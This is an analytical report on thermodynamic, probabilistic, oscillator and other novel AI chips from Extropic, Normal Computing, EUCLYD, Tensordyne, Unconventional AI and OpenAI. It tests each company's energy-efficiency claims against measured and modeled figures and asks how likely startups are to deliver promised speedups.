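The physicist Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has designed a machine of this continuous kind that generates images. Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, uses 784 fluctuating units to display a 28-by-28 image and 512 hidden units to help form it. He trained it in a digital simulation:

1. Impose a handwritten digit on the display units with the couplings between units switched off, then fade the digit until only noise remains.
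2. Calculate how likely a machine with a given set of couplings would be to produce the same motion in reverse.
3. Adjust the couplings to raise that likelihood, and repeat with many fading runs.
4. Switch on the trained couplings, start from noise and let the units move.

Digits then emerged from the noise. Whitelam also showed that the couplings most likely to reverse the fading are the ones that release the least heat while generating an image. He trained the machine on only three digits and presented it as a proof of principle. Some of its outputs blended digits, and one digit had inverted colors.

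*Physical Review Letters* published the work in January 2026. Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks* reports that scientists have "built" the computer and that it uses orders of magnitude less energy than typical AI systems, but Whitelam's machine has only been simulated.

The size of the simulated machine allows a rough estimate of the energy saving. Its 1,296 units each have an energy scale of about 10 kT, so forming an image might release about 13,000 kT, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. A digital network with the same 532,224 couplings, run for 10 to 100 denoising steps at the baseline of 10¹³ FLOP per joule, would use 1 to 11 microjoules, which is ten to eleven orders of magnitude more.

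That ratio compares a whole digital calculation with only the heat from the units' own motion. Reading 784 voltages with today's 8-bit converters would take 0.55 nanojoules, ten million times that heat. Including the readout energy cuts the saving to between 2,000 and 20,000 times. A real machine would also need powered circuits to hold half a million couplings at their set strengths. The comparison also overstates the energy a digital calculation needs, since a network that has to learn only three images would need far fewer weights.

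Whitelam's later work also uses simulations. *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (2026) calculates the work and heat of such a machine across 10,000 test images. *Online local learning for generative thermodynamic computing* (2026) tests how noise and limited precision affect training, and distinguishes the precision needed to store the couplings from that needed to update them.

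### Normal Computing's board and chip

Normal Computing, a New York startup, has built a small machine that computes with fluctuating voltages. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes the machine, a circuit board with eight cells, each made of a resistor, a coil and a capacitor. Switchable capacitors connect every cell to every other. The group used the board to draw random samples and to invert matrices.

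The inversion works because a stiffer system fluctuates less. If a single cell has energy ax²/2, its voltage x has variance kT/a, so measuring the variance gives 1/a. With eight cells, the couplings represent a matrix A, and the covariance matrix of the voltages is kT times the inverse of A.

The answer is an average over many readings, and measuring a variance to within 1% takes about 20,000 independent ones. Whitelam puts the time constant of this kind of board at about a microsecond, so the readings would take at least 20 milliseconds. A laptop inverts an eight-by-eight matrix thousands of times faster. The method could be faster only for much larger matrices, because the digital work grows with the cube of the matrix's width.

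The board also needed artificial noise because, by the kT/C formula, the natural noise on a one-nanofarad capacitor, a common size on circuit boards, is only about 2 microvolts. The experiment therefore confirmed the mathematics in hardware but did not test whether natural thermal noise saves energy. A chip's capacitors are much smaller, and at one femtofarad the noise reaches 2 millivolts. In 2025 Normal Computing announced the tape-out of CN101, a chip for linear algebra and random sampling, but a chip's energy use can't be measured until after tape-out.

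### Extropic's 10,000-fold estimate

The best-known claims about sampling hardware come from Extropic, an American startup that builds p-bits out of ordinary transistors. Jelinčič and colleagues, most of whom work there, estimate that a chip of their design could generate small images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses.

The benchmark is Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 pictures of clothing, with every pixel reduced to black or white. Because a single Boltzmann machine can take a long time to settle, the design chains up to eight of them, each of which removes part of the noise. A coupling to the noisy input keeps each machine's output close to that input, so the machine rarely has to cross between very different patterns. A single large machine built from the same circuits would settle so slowly that it would use several orders of magnitude more energy.

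The energy per image is

E = T × K × L² × E꜀

where T is the number of machines in the chain, K the number of rounds each one runs, L² the number of p-bits in each and E꜀ the energy of one update. With 8 machines, 250 rounds and a 70-by-70 grid, an image takes 9.8 million updates. At the modeled 2 femtojoules each, that is 20 nanojoules. A 10,000-fold saving then implies about 0.2 millijoules for the GPU.

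Jelinčič and colleagues calculated the GPU's energy by dividing the number of FLOP by the manufacturer's figure for FLOP per joule. Real GPUs fall short of that figure, so this part of the comparison favors the GPU. The group built and tested the noise circuit, which responds to its input voltage as a p-bit should and takes about 100 nanoseconds to produce a fresh value. But nobody has measured the 2 femtojoules per update, which the group estimated from simulations of that circuit and physical models of the wiring, clock and input circuits. A GPU simulating the chip generated the images.

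Two femtojoules is about 490,000 kT, so the design operates far above the thermal limit. It saves energy by replacing digital arithmetic. Most p-bits in the model have 12 neighbors, and multiplying a weight by +1 or −1 only changes its sign, so a digital chip would need about 12 additions per update. At 100 femtojoules each, they would take 1.2 picojoules, or 600 times the modeled energy. The rest of the 10,000-fold saving presumably comes from the GPU's lower efficiency and from the different neural networks it runs.

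The advantage shrank on a harder test than black-and-white pictures of shoes. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, Jelinčič and colleagues added a neural network that translates between colors and p-bits. This network was about a tenth the size of a purely neural model that produced images of equal quality, so the whole system would use roughly a tenth of the energy. Even p-bits that used no energy would barely lower the total, because the neural network accounts for nearly all of it.

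They call this a naive first attempt and expect better results from training the two parts together. But adding p-bits to the Boltzmann machine's grid improved the images only when each p-bit also had more neighbors or more rounds to settle, and both use more energy.

### The Z1 chip

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced the tape-out of Z1, the company's first large chip. It has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbors. Extropic lists a sampling rate above 50 megahertz and power below one watt. If every p-bit updates 50 million times a second, the chip makes 1.35 × 10¹³ updates per second and, at one watt, uses 74 femtojoules for each.

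That is 37 times the 2 femtojoules in the earlier model. A chip that used all 74 femtojoules would be about 270 times as efficient as a GPU on the clothing images, instead of 10,000 times. Extropic gives only a minimum speed and a maximum power, so the true energy use could be much lower. The company also lists 215,904 coupling parameters, although 16 connections per p-bit make about 2.2 million couplings. It doesn't say whether couplings share parameters.

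Extropic plans to sell Z1 on small sticks with two chips and on cards with sixteen, and to link enough cards for a billion p-bits. Its *Thermodynamic Hardware* lists both for early access in 2027. Outside users can already test the company's p-bits on the XTR-0, a desktop machine built around an earlier prototype. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) describes a compiler meant to make the chips easier to program by turning each random step of a program into a small Boltzmann machine.

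### A language model on p-bits

Image generators are a small part of AI computing, so Extropic has also tried to run language models on Z1. The company's paper *Z1T* (September 4, 2026) estimates that a family of "transformer-like" models would use less than 1% as much energy on a system of Z1 chips as on NVIDIA's H100.

These models average many of the chip's random samples to get ordinary numbers, rather than using individual samples as results. By the rule given earlier, a p-bit with input I has an average value of tanh(I), a curve that neural networks often use to limit a neuron's output. The p-bits thus compute a weighted sum and its tanh at once. To fit the chip, the models use 4-bit weights, limit each output to four inputs, and replace the usual attention between tokens with a simpler operation.

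The energy saving depends on how many samples each average needs. With 256 samples at 2 femtojoules each, one output takes about 0.5 picojoules. Rubin would need four multiplications and four additions, which take 0.4 picojoules at its peak FP4 efficiency. With 16 samples, the p-bits would use about a thirteenth of Rubin's energy, but the typical error could reach a quarter of the largest possible output.

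Operations that don't fit Z1 go to an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. MindStudio's *Extropic Z1* reports that the FPGA uses over 95% of the system's energy. By Amdahl's law, even p-bits that used no energy would make the system at most about 1.05 times as efficient, so any large further gain would have to come from the FPGA.

The released model, Z1T-0, suggests why the helper has so much to compute. mlx-community's *Z1T-0 (MLX)*, a version converted for Apple computers, has about 1.24 billion weights. Nearly all of them are in two tables of 50,257 × 12,288 entries each, which convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Producing a token requires multiplying by every entry in the second table. This dense calculation doesn't fit a chip with four inputs per output, so the helper presumably does it.

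Sparse models also need roughly ten times as many operations to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, according to MindStudio's reading of Extropic's chart. If the hundredfold estimate compares models of equal quality, each operation must use about a thousandth of the energy it would take on an H100. If it compares equal numbers of operations, the energy saving at equal quality is only about tenfold.

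The advantage also depends on the GPU used for comparison. Rubin does 3.4 times as many FP8 operations per joule as the H100, so a hundredfold advantage over the H100 would be about thirtyfold over Rubin.

The Apple version of Z1T-0 generates text that matches the original's output token for token, contrary to MindStudio's statement that nobody can yet generate text with the model. Its makers describe a small, four-layer research model whose text is "short and repetitive." Extropic calls the work preliminary and says it designed Z1 before considering language models.

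The table sorts the company's main claims by the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A transistor circuit makes random bits with adjustable odds, with a fresh value about every 100 ns | Measured |
| One update takes about 2 fJ | Modeled, from circuit simulations and physical estimates |
| 10,000 times less energy than a GPU on black-and-white clothing images | Modeled |
| About 10 times less energy on small color photographs | Modeled, with a neural network doing part of the work |
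| Over 100 times less energy than an H100 on sparse language models | Modeled, including an FPGA helper |
| Z1 runs above 50 MHz on less than 1 W | Company specification |
| Z1 sticks, cards and a billion-p-bit cluster | Promised for 2027 |

### The argument over sampling hardware

Extropic mainly argues that today's AI models suit GPUs because GPUs were available, and that other hardware would have led to other models. *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* says that demand has since shifted toward probabilistic work limited by energy, and that this justifies starting again. If so, a fair test would compare the best model for each kind of hardware rather than run existing models on p-bits. The Fashion-MNIST estimate makes such a comparison, but only on an easy task. The Z1T work is the first attempt on a commercially important task, and it relies mostly on a conventional chip.

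The company also argues that its design is easier to manufacture than earlier p-bits, many of which used magnetic devices that chip factories can't yet combine closely with transistors. Extropic's circuits need only transistors and can be made with older manufacturing processes. Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million to develop the chips and qualify an American factory.

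Skeptics say the technology is old stochastic computing under a new name, with unsolved problems of variation between circuits, according to Improve the News' *Extropic Unveils Thermodynamic 10,000x Energy Saving AI Chips*. The first criticism has little bearing on energy use, and Extropic partly concedes it. Its *TSU 101* (2025) acknowledges that similar academic designs have existed for decades and claims only that Extropic is the first to make one that standard factories can produce at scale.

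Variation is a more serious problem, because a p-bit with slightly wrong odds distorts the whole network's probabilities. Jelinčič and colleagues simulated about 200 copies of their noise circuit under each of three sets of manufacturing conditions and found that it still worked reliably. They simulated the circuits individually, whereas Z1 needs more than a quarter of a million to work accurately together.

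Others doubt the timing. XPU.pub (2024) noted that radically new chip technologies usually take years to catch on and seldom prove viable. In July 2026, IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) still put a commercial chip years away, while Extropic was planning one for 2027.

Kerem Çamsarı, an engineer whose group has built a programmable computer with a million p-bits, is more optimistic about the physics. In UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, he says the real question is whether such hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed at the tasks that suit it. Çamsarı co-founded Flucta, a competing startup, so he too has a stake in the answer. A fair test would compare the time and energy used by a finished chip and its helper with those used by a current GPU to produce output of the same quality.

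## Whether a company can deliver a speedup that physics allows

Finished chips that anyone can test this way are rare, so buyers and investors usually have to judge a company by its projections. A promised thousandfold speedup can involve three different claims:

1. No known law of physics forbids it.
2. Someone will achieve it some day.
3. This company will achieve it by a stated date.

The third claim can't be likelier than either of the first two, because a company that delivers the speedup on time also proves them. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that physics allows the speedup and a 1% chance that the company will deliver it by 2031. Proof that physics allows it would raise that 1% to 2%. The proof wouldn't change the estimate of an investor who already trusted the physics.

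Evidence about physics also can't show which companies are good, because it applies to all of them equally. Extropic's p-bits and Vaire's reversible circuits both have ample headroom below the limits described earlier, but a design that never worked would have that headroom too.

### Working through a thousandfold claim

Suppose a startup announces that its chip, due in 2030, will perform 1,000 times as many operations per joule as a GPU. According to the small print, the GPU is NVIDIA's H100 at FP16, the new chip uses 4-bit numbers, and the figure comes from a simulation. The claimed efficiency is 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which is below the estimated limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ for ordinary digital chips at FP4, so physics doesn't rule it out.

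The table corrects the claim one question at a time. The losses in the second and third rows are invented, and the other losses come from figures given earlier.

| Question | Correction | Gain left |
|---|---|---|
| Is the comparison with a current chip at the same precision? | Rubin at FP4 is 14 times as efficient as the H100 at FP16 | 73 |
| Are the answers as good? | The new chip needs 1.5 times as many operations for equal quality | 49 |
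| Did anyone measure it? | The finished chip uses twice the simulated energy | 24 |
| What share of the system's energy does it affect? | Arithmetic uses 7 of the 27 millijoules per token | 1.3 |
| How far will rivals have moved? | GPU systems improve by 40% a year for four years | 0.35 |

The fourth row is the example of a 70-billion-weight model serving 200 users, with everything stored in 4 bits. Reading the weights and contexts still takes 20 millijoules however efficient the arithmetic is, so by Amdahl's law it limits the total gain. The last row is the least favorable to the startup because it assumes that the startup has to use today's memory while its rivals use improved memory. If the startup could buy the same improved memory, it would keep a lead of about 1.3 times.

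A chip would do better if it also stored the weights where it multiplied by them. It would need about half as much energy as Rubin when each serves 200 users, and about a hundredth when each serves one, because an ordinary chip would then spend 1.4 joules per token on reading weights. A company could therefore accurately claim a twofold or a hundredfold energy improvement for the same chip, depending on how many users it serves.

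The value of a 1.3-fold lead in energy efficiency depends on the chip's price. Suppose a GPU costs $50,000 and lasts five years, which is $10,000 a year, and its share of the site's electricity costs $2,200 a year. The startup's chip would save about $550 of electricity a year, so a price 6% higher than the GPU's would cancel the saving. A site that can't get more power would value the chip more, because it could produce a third more tokens from the same supply. Small companies also spread their development costs over fewer sales. A $100 million design adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 10,000 of them, and $100 if it sells a million.

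Customers also need software that runs on the chip, and AI models keep changing. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI models on local hardware improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better chips. A new chip benefits from better models only if it can run them.

The GPU's figure needs as much checking as the startup's own. According to *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, prominent public estimates overstate the energy AI queries use by 4 to 20 times because they assume conditions unlike those of a real service. A startup that compared its hardware with such an estimate would overstate its advantage by the same factor. The same study projects that improvements in models, serving software and hardware will cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20, and none of these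 improvements would need a new kind of computer.

### A measured gain: OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is an example of a good result on real silicon. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. On three open models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput and finished each request 1.7 to 3.6 times faster.

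Leading AI chips improve by 40% a year, so a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 equals 14 to 23 months of progress. OpenAI ran the tests itself and divided performance by the chips' rated power rather than the power of the whole system. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but drew no more than 550 in the tests, so the figure for Jalapeño is conservative. The comparison also leaves out Rubin, NVIDIA's newer generation.

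The same announcement includes much larger gains. At 169 tokens per second, the fastest that NVIDIA's system could serve DeepSeek R1 to a single user, Jalapeño produced 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt. The equivalent figures for the other two models were 54 and 56. A GPU system running at its top speed serves very few users at once, so its output per watt falls sharply. Jalapeño's top speed on DeepSeek R1 is about four times higher, and it still serves many users at 169 tokens per second. A customer who needs instant replies could therefore get about a hundred times as many tokens per kilowatt, while one who processes documents overnight would get 1.7 times as many.

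OpenAI planned to begin deploying the chip by the end of 2026. It knew which models the chip would run and was its own first customer, advantages that few startups have.

### Tensordyne: twice the arithmetic, twenty times the claim

Tensordyne, a startup based in California and Germany, projects that 72 of its Napier chips will run large language models four times as fast as 72 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips on a fifth of the power, according to an IEEE Spectrum article republished by Telkom University. That would be a 20-fold gain in tokens per joule.

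Napier multiplies by adding logarithms, an approach Dally also favors. XPU.pub's *Tensordyne Napier Slashes Costs and Boosts Token Rates* gives its peak speed as 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second at 300 watts, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. The per-joule figure is twice that of the GB300's chip and about 30% below Rubin's. Lower-energy arithmetic can therefore explain only a factor of 2 out of the 20.

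The rest would have to come from keeping the multipliers busy. Tensordyne expects a rack of 288 Napiers to produce 13 times as many tokens on DeepSeek R1 as a rack of 72 GB300 chips. The Napier rack has only 1.7 times the peak speed, so it would have to produce nearly eight times as many tokens for each operation its multipliers could perform. That is possible in principle, because GPUs running language models are often idle while they wait for data. Napier has 256 megabytes of fast memory on each chip and a network designed to avoid long delays. But how busy a chip will be depends on software and network traffic, which are harder to simulate than a multiplier.

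Customers also have to convert their models to logarithmic numbers. ServeTheHome suggests that software may be the harder part of the launch, because many developers already rely on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. Tensordyne sent Napier to the factory in mid-2026 and plans to sell systems from the second half of 2027. By then Napier will be competing with Rubin, which already performs 2.7 times as many FP8 operations per joule as the GB300's chip, or with a successor to Rubin.

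### EUCLYD's hundredfold gain per token

EUCLYD, a startup in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, has working chips. Engineers Online's *Euclyd krijgt eerste programmeerbare AI-processor binnen tien weken aan de praat* (2026) reports that a complete language model was running on several of them ten weeks after the first ones arrived from Samsung's factory. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) describes a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency as the company's estimate for a future rack, although the article's opening credits the current chip with "demonstrating a 100x improvement".

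EUCLYD reports that its existing chip, made on an 8-nanometer process, uses 4.1 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition. Judging by its peak speeds, Rubin needs about 0.9 picojoules at FP16, 0.2 at FP8 and 0.1 at FP4. EUCLYD's chip therefore uses between 5 and 40 times as much energy as Rubin, depending on the precision behind EUCLYD's figure, which the article doesn't give. The older process explains part of the difference, and EUCLYD expects to use less than 1 picojoule at 2 nanometers.

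The planned rack would perform 1.024 × 10¹⁸ FP4 operations per second on 125 kilowatts. That is 8 × 10¹² operations per joule, a little over half the figure for a Rubin site at the same precision, or 0.24 picojoules for each pair of one multiplication and one addition. The two sets of numbers agree if the 4.1 picojoules are for 16-bit numbers, because EUCLYD's design does FP4 operations four times as fast as FP16 ones, and a quarter of 1 picojoule is 0.25. Arithmetic would then leave almost no power for memory unless the 2-nanometer figure falls well below 1 picojoule.

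A hundredfold gain per token thus can't come from arithmetic. IO+'s *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem* reports that Euclyd modeled its rack running Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta. The rack would generate 7.68 million tokens per second, or 61 per joule. It is unclear whether these figures include prompt tokens, which the model only reads, so the table gives OpenAI's test results for NVIDIA's systems both with and without them. Each request in those tests had about 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 answer tokens.

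| System | Model | Weights used per token | Tokens per joule, prompt and answer | Tokens per joule, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, measured | GPT-OSS 120B | 5 billion | 45 | 5 |
| GB300, measured | DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 12 | 1.3 |
| EUCLYD rack, modeled | Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 61 | 61 |

EUCLYD's lead is between 1.4 and 5 times if every token is counted. If only answer tokens are counted, the lead is between 12 and 47 times, but NVIDIA's figures then still include the work of reading the prompt. The table slightly favors NVIDIA because it counts only the rated power of NVIDIA's chips, but EUCLYD would still have a hundredfold lead only over a GPU system running far from its best.

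A rival that used 100 times as much energy per token as EUCLYD's rack would use 1.6 joules. On Rubin, the arithmetic for one Maverick token would take 1.7 millijoules at peak efficiency, so the rival would be using almost a thousand times the energy its arithmetic requires. Such a rival would be a system serving a few users very quickly. The B300 described earlier used almost a thousand times the energy its arithmetic required while serving one user on untuned software.

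EUCLYD tries to reduce this waste with faster memory. IO+ gives a bandwidth of 8,000 terabytes per second for each of the rack's 32 chip packages, several hundred times Rubin's. But each package gets only 3.9 kilowatts. At full bandwidth, that allows at most 0.06 picojoules per bit, a third of what Adiletta and colleagues estimate for opening a row of ordinary memory cells. Either the memory will run far below its peak most of the time, or it will have to be much more efficient than the designs described earlier. The present chip's figure of 4.1 picojoules doesn't show which, because it covers only arithmetic.

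EUCLYD raised more than €200 million in September 2026 and plans full production of the rack in 2028. If GPU efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, it will about double by then.

### Unconventional AI's thousandfold goal

Unconventional AI, a California company led by the former Intel AI chief Naveen Rao, is aiming for "1000x efficiency in 5 years". Krishnamoorthy's *The next substrate for intelligence*, a company presentation, states this goal and cites biology as proof that it is possible. The brain is weak evidence for this, since even the highest estimate of its arithmetic per joule is only 500 times the baseline for current chips.

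The company plans to compute with coupled oscillators, circuits that repeat a cycle over and over. Each oscillator has a phase, its position in the cycle, and the couplings pull the phases of different oscillators together or push them apart. A standard equation for this, the Kuramoto model, gives the speed at which phase θᵢ drifts relative to its natural rhythm:

change in θᵢ per second = the sum over j of Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

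The strengths Kᵢⱼ act like a neural network's weights. In June 2026 the company released Un-0, an image generator that starts the oscillators at random phases and lets them interact. A small conventional neural network, the decoder, then turns the final phases into a picture.

The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* reports that Un-0 ran entirely as a software simulation and that the thousandfold saving was a projection. It also reports results comparable to diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, but Unconventional AI's *Un-0* model page lists training on images of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. The first version of Stable Diffusion made images of 512 by 512 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as the larger Un-0 size.

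*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents two systems similar to Un-0 and tests them on 32-by-32 color photographs. The oscillator system, with 4,096 units, had an FID of 5.4, compared with 8.9 for Un-0. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, so lower is better. The new designs also don't need to rewrite some of their couplings whenever the user asks for a different kind of object, as Un-0 does. On a physical chip, rewriting them would mean reprogramming and recalibrating the hardware.

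Sun and colleagues then simulated a circuit for their other system, which settles voltages instead of phases. Its core would use 0.11 microjoules per image, about 2% of the 5.9 microjoules the whole system would use with the decoder running on a special low-energy accelerator. Making the core a thousand times more efficient would therefore improve the whole system's efficiency by a factor of only 1.02. The decoder isn't enough by itself, though. In the oscillator system, a decoder fed random numbers scored 10.1, worse than the average of 5.4 with the oscillators.

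In *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, Wang (2026) estimated that an oscillator core uses 23 microjoules to generate a small black-and-white image of a digit or a piece of clothing. That is about a hundredth of the energy the digital alternatives use, but 200 times the figure Sun and colleagues gave for their core. The circuits and tasks differ, but a gap this wide suggests that nobody can yet predict the energy use of such hardware to within a factor of ten.

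Unconventional AI has moved faster than it planned. When it raised $475 million in December 2025, it expected to spend three years on research and to take five years to reach a product. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the company had developed its first test chip and nearly finished a second, but gave no measurements from the chip. That month, the company also bought NeuReality, an Israeli chip designer, to gain about 40 engineers with experience finishing products. Globes quotes Rao as calling the thousandfold goal "a systems problem as much as a physics problem." This fits Sun and colleagues' design, in which the oscillators use a small share of the energy.

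Globes also writes that the company's chip uses a technology "1,000 times more energy efficient than Nvidia's," presenting a goal as a result. Its longer Hebrew report, *בכ-200 מיליון דולר*, notes that Rao has yet to show that oscillators can match good language models. If he reaches the thousandfold goal in five years, measured against chips from the start of the project, and GPUs improve by 40% a year, his lead over them would be about 190-fold.

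### What earlier chip startups delivered

Some startups have announced large gains and then gone many years without shipping a product. Tachyum, founded in 2016, claimed that its Prodigy processor would deliver up to 21 times the AI performance per rack of NVIDIA's future Rubin Ultra. HotHardware's *Tachyum Claims Its 1024 Core, 6GHz Prodigy AI Chip Crushes NVIDIA's Rubin* notes that Tachyum had not yet shipped a chip and that the design relied on a memory speed that didn't exist. It adds that NVIDIA also bases its early figures on simulations, but has a history of shipping what it announces.

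Kahn (2024), in *Startup with 'radical' concept for AI chips emerges from stealth*, describes a similar case at an earlier stage. The British company Fractile had simulated a chip that would run language models 100 times faster and 10 times more cheaply than NVIDIA's GPUs, but had not yet made a test chip. Its target for performance per watt was a factor of 20. Kahn notes that a new design takes at least two years to reach full production, by which time AI models may need something else. This has already happened to Tensordyne. According to XPU.pub, it began in 2017 as Recogni and built image-recognition chips for cars, just as the type of neural network behind today's language models was first appearing.

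Several companies that did make chips closed or were sold for disappointing sums. Globes reports that, in a bad year for Israeli chip companies, Pliops closed, NeuroBlade was sold to Amazon's cloud division for a small undisclosed price, and Hailo's sale lost its investors hundreds of millions of dollars. NeuReality, which had raised $105 million, did better. It sold for an estimated $150 million to $200 million, though investors had valued it at $220 million in 2023.

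Other companies have put hardware into service. Groq and Cerebras now supply the chips that generate text in systems sold by NVIDIA and Amazon. AMD has bought Taalas. NextSilicon, another Israeli startup, has installed 128 of its Maverick-2 accelerators at Sandia National Laboratories and four at Los Alamos. According to ServerNews' *LANL испытает ускорители Maverick-2*, one chip matches current GPUs on a standard scientific benchmark while using half the energy. NextSilicon also wrote a compiler that accepts existing programs in C, Python, Fortran or CUDA, so customers don't have to rewrite their code.

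Working chips have shown gains closer to 2x than to 100x on a broad range of tasks. Taalas's tenfold saving is the main exception, and it required a chip that runs only one model. This list overrepresents companies that attracted press coverage, so it isn't a reliable basis for estimating a success rate.

A company must also get from a test chip to volume production. Bolt Graphics, which claims a 17-fold lower cost of computing, has sent its first test chip to the factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bolt Graphics tapes out its first Zeus GPU test chip*. Customers will use that chip for benchmarks, and volume production isn't due until the last quarter of 2027.

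### Does AI shorten the path?

The best evidence that AI can speed up chip development comes from OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. It took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, and OpenAI says AI models shortened the rounds of design and checking and improved the arithmetic circuits. AI also helped with the software that new chips usually lack. Engineers using OpenAI's coding agent got three models that weren't in the original plan running at high performance within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' code, a gain as large as the chip's whole advantage per watt.

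Rao also credits AI tools with his company's early test chips. Suppliers of such tools are even more optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports the vendor's claim that its program cuts chip design from months to days, with more than 40 customer projects so far. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, the founders describe how their AI method for arranging the parts of a chip went from research into Google's products. Sequoia is an investor, so its account isn't neutral either.

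Faster design helps most with the risk that Kahn describes. If a company can design a chip in one year instead of three, a new type of model is less likely to make the chip obsolete before it is finished, and the company has time to discard a failed design and try again.

Design is only part of the work, however. If design takes two years of a five-year project, making it ten times faster shortens the project to 3.2 years, by Amdahl's law. The factory still needs months to make each version, and the company still has to test it, qualify it for production and find customers.

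Estimates of an AI-designed chip's performance can also be too high. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes Frostbite, a processor that AI agents designed and nobody has manufactured. In simulation, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor core, but only 3.83 times as much on the 15 test programs that the agents had not tuned it for. The agents' first estimates were also far from what was physically possible. Simulators for digital logic are good enough to catch such mistakes. With oscillators, p-bits and analog memory cells, small differences between devices affect the answer, so a company learns more from making the chip. AI does little to speed up that manufacturing.

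NVIDIA, AMD and Google can use the same tools, so AI may bring a large speedup sooner without improving any particular startup's position against its rivals.

### One company or any company

Fortune (2026) describes a growing group of startups that are looking for alternatives to conventional AI hardware. Suppose there are 50 serious attempts, and each has a 2% chance of delivering a very large gain by a given date. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

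1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

although any company named in advance will almost certainly fail.

The companies' chances of success aren't fully independent, because many of them depend on the same memory, factories and models. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle stops them all, and that each company has a 4% chance of succeeding otherwise. Any given company's chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 44%.

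The second of the three claims is also easier to satisfy because it has no deadline and doesn't depend on who owns the idea. Attempts that start after today's startups have closed count, as does a design that Amazon or AMD buys and finishes. Established chipmakers can also reach the speedup by steady improvement, but the recent 40% annual pace relied on one-time gains, so this route is slower than it looks.

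Choosing the company that claims the largest speedup doesn't improve the odds that the speedup will be delivered. If 50 teams simulate their designs and each makes errors, the largest projected speedup is likely to come from a team whose errors inflated its estimate.
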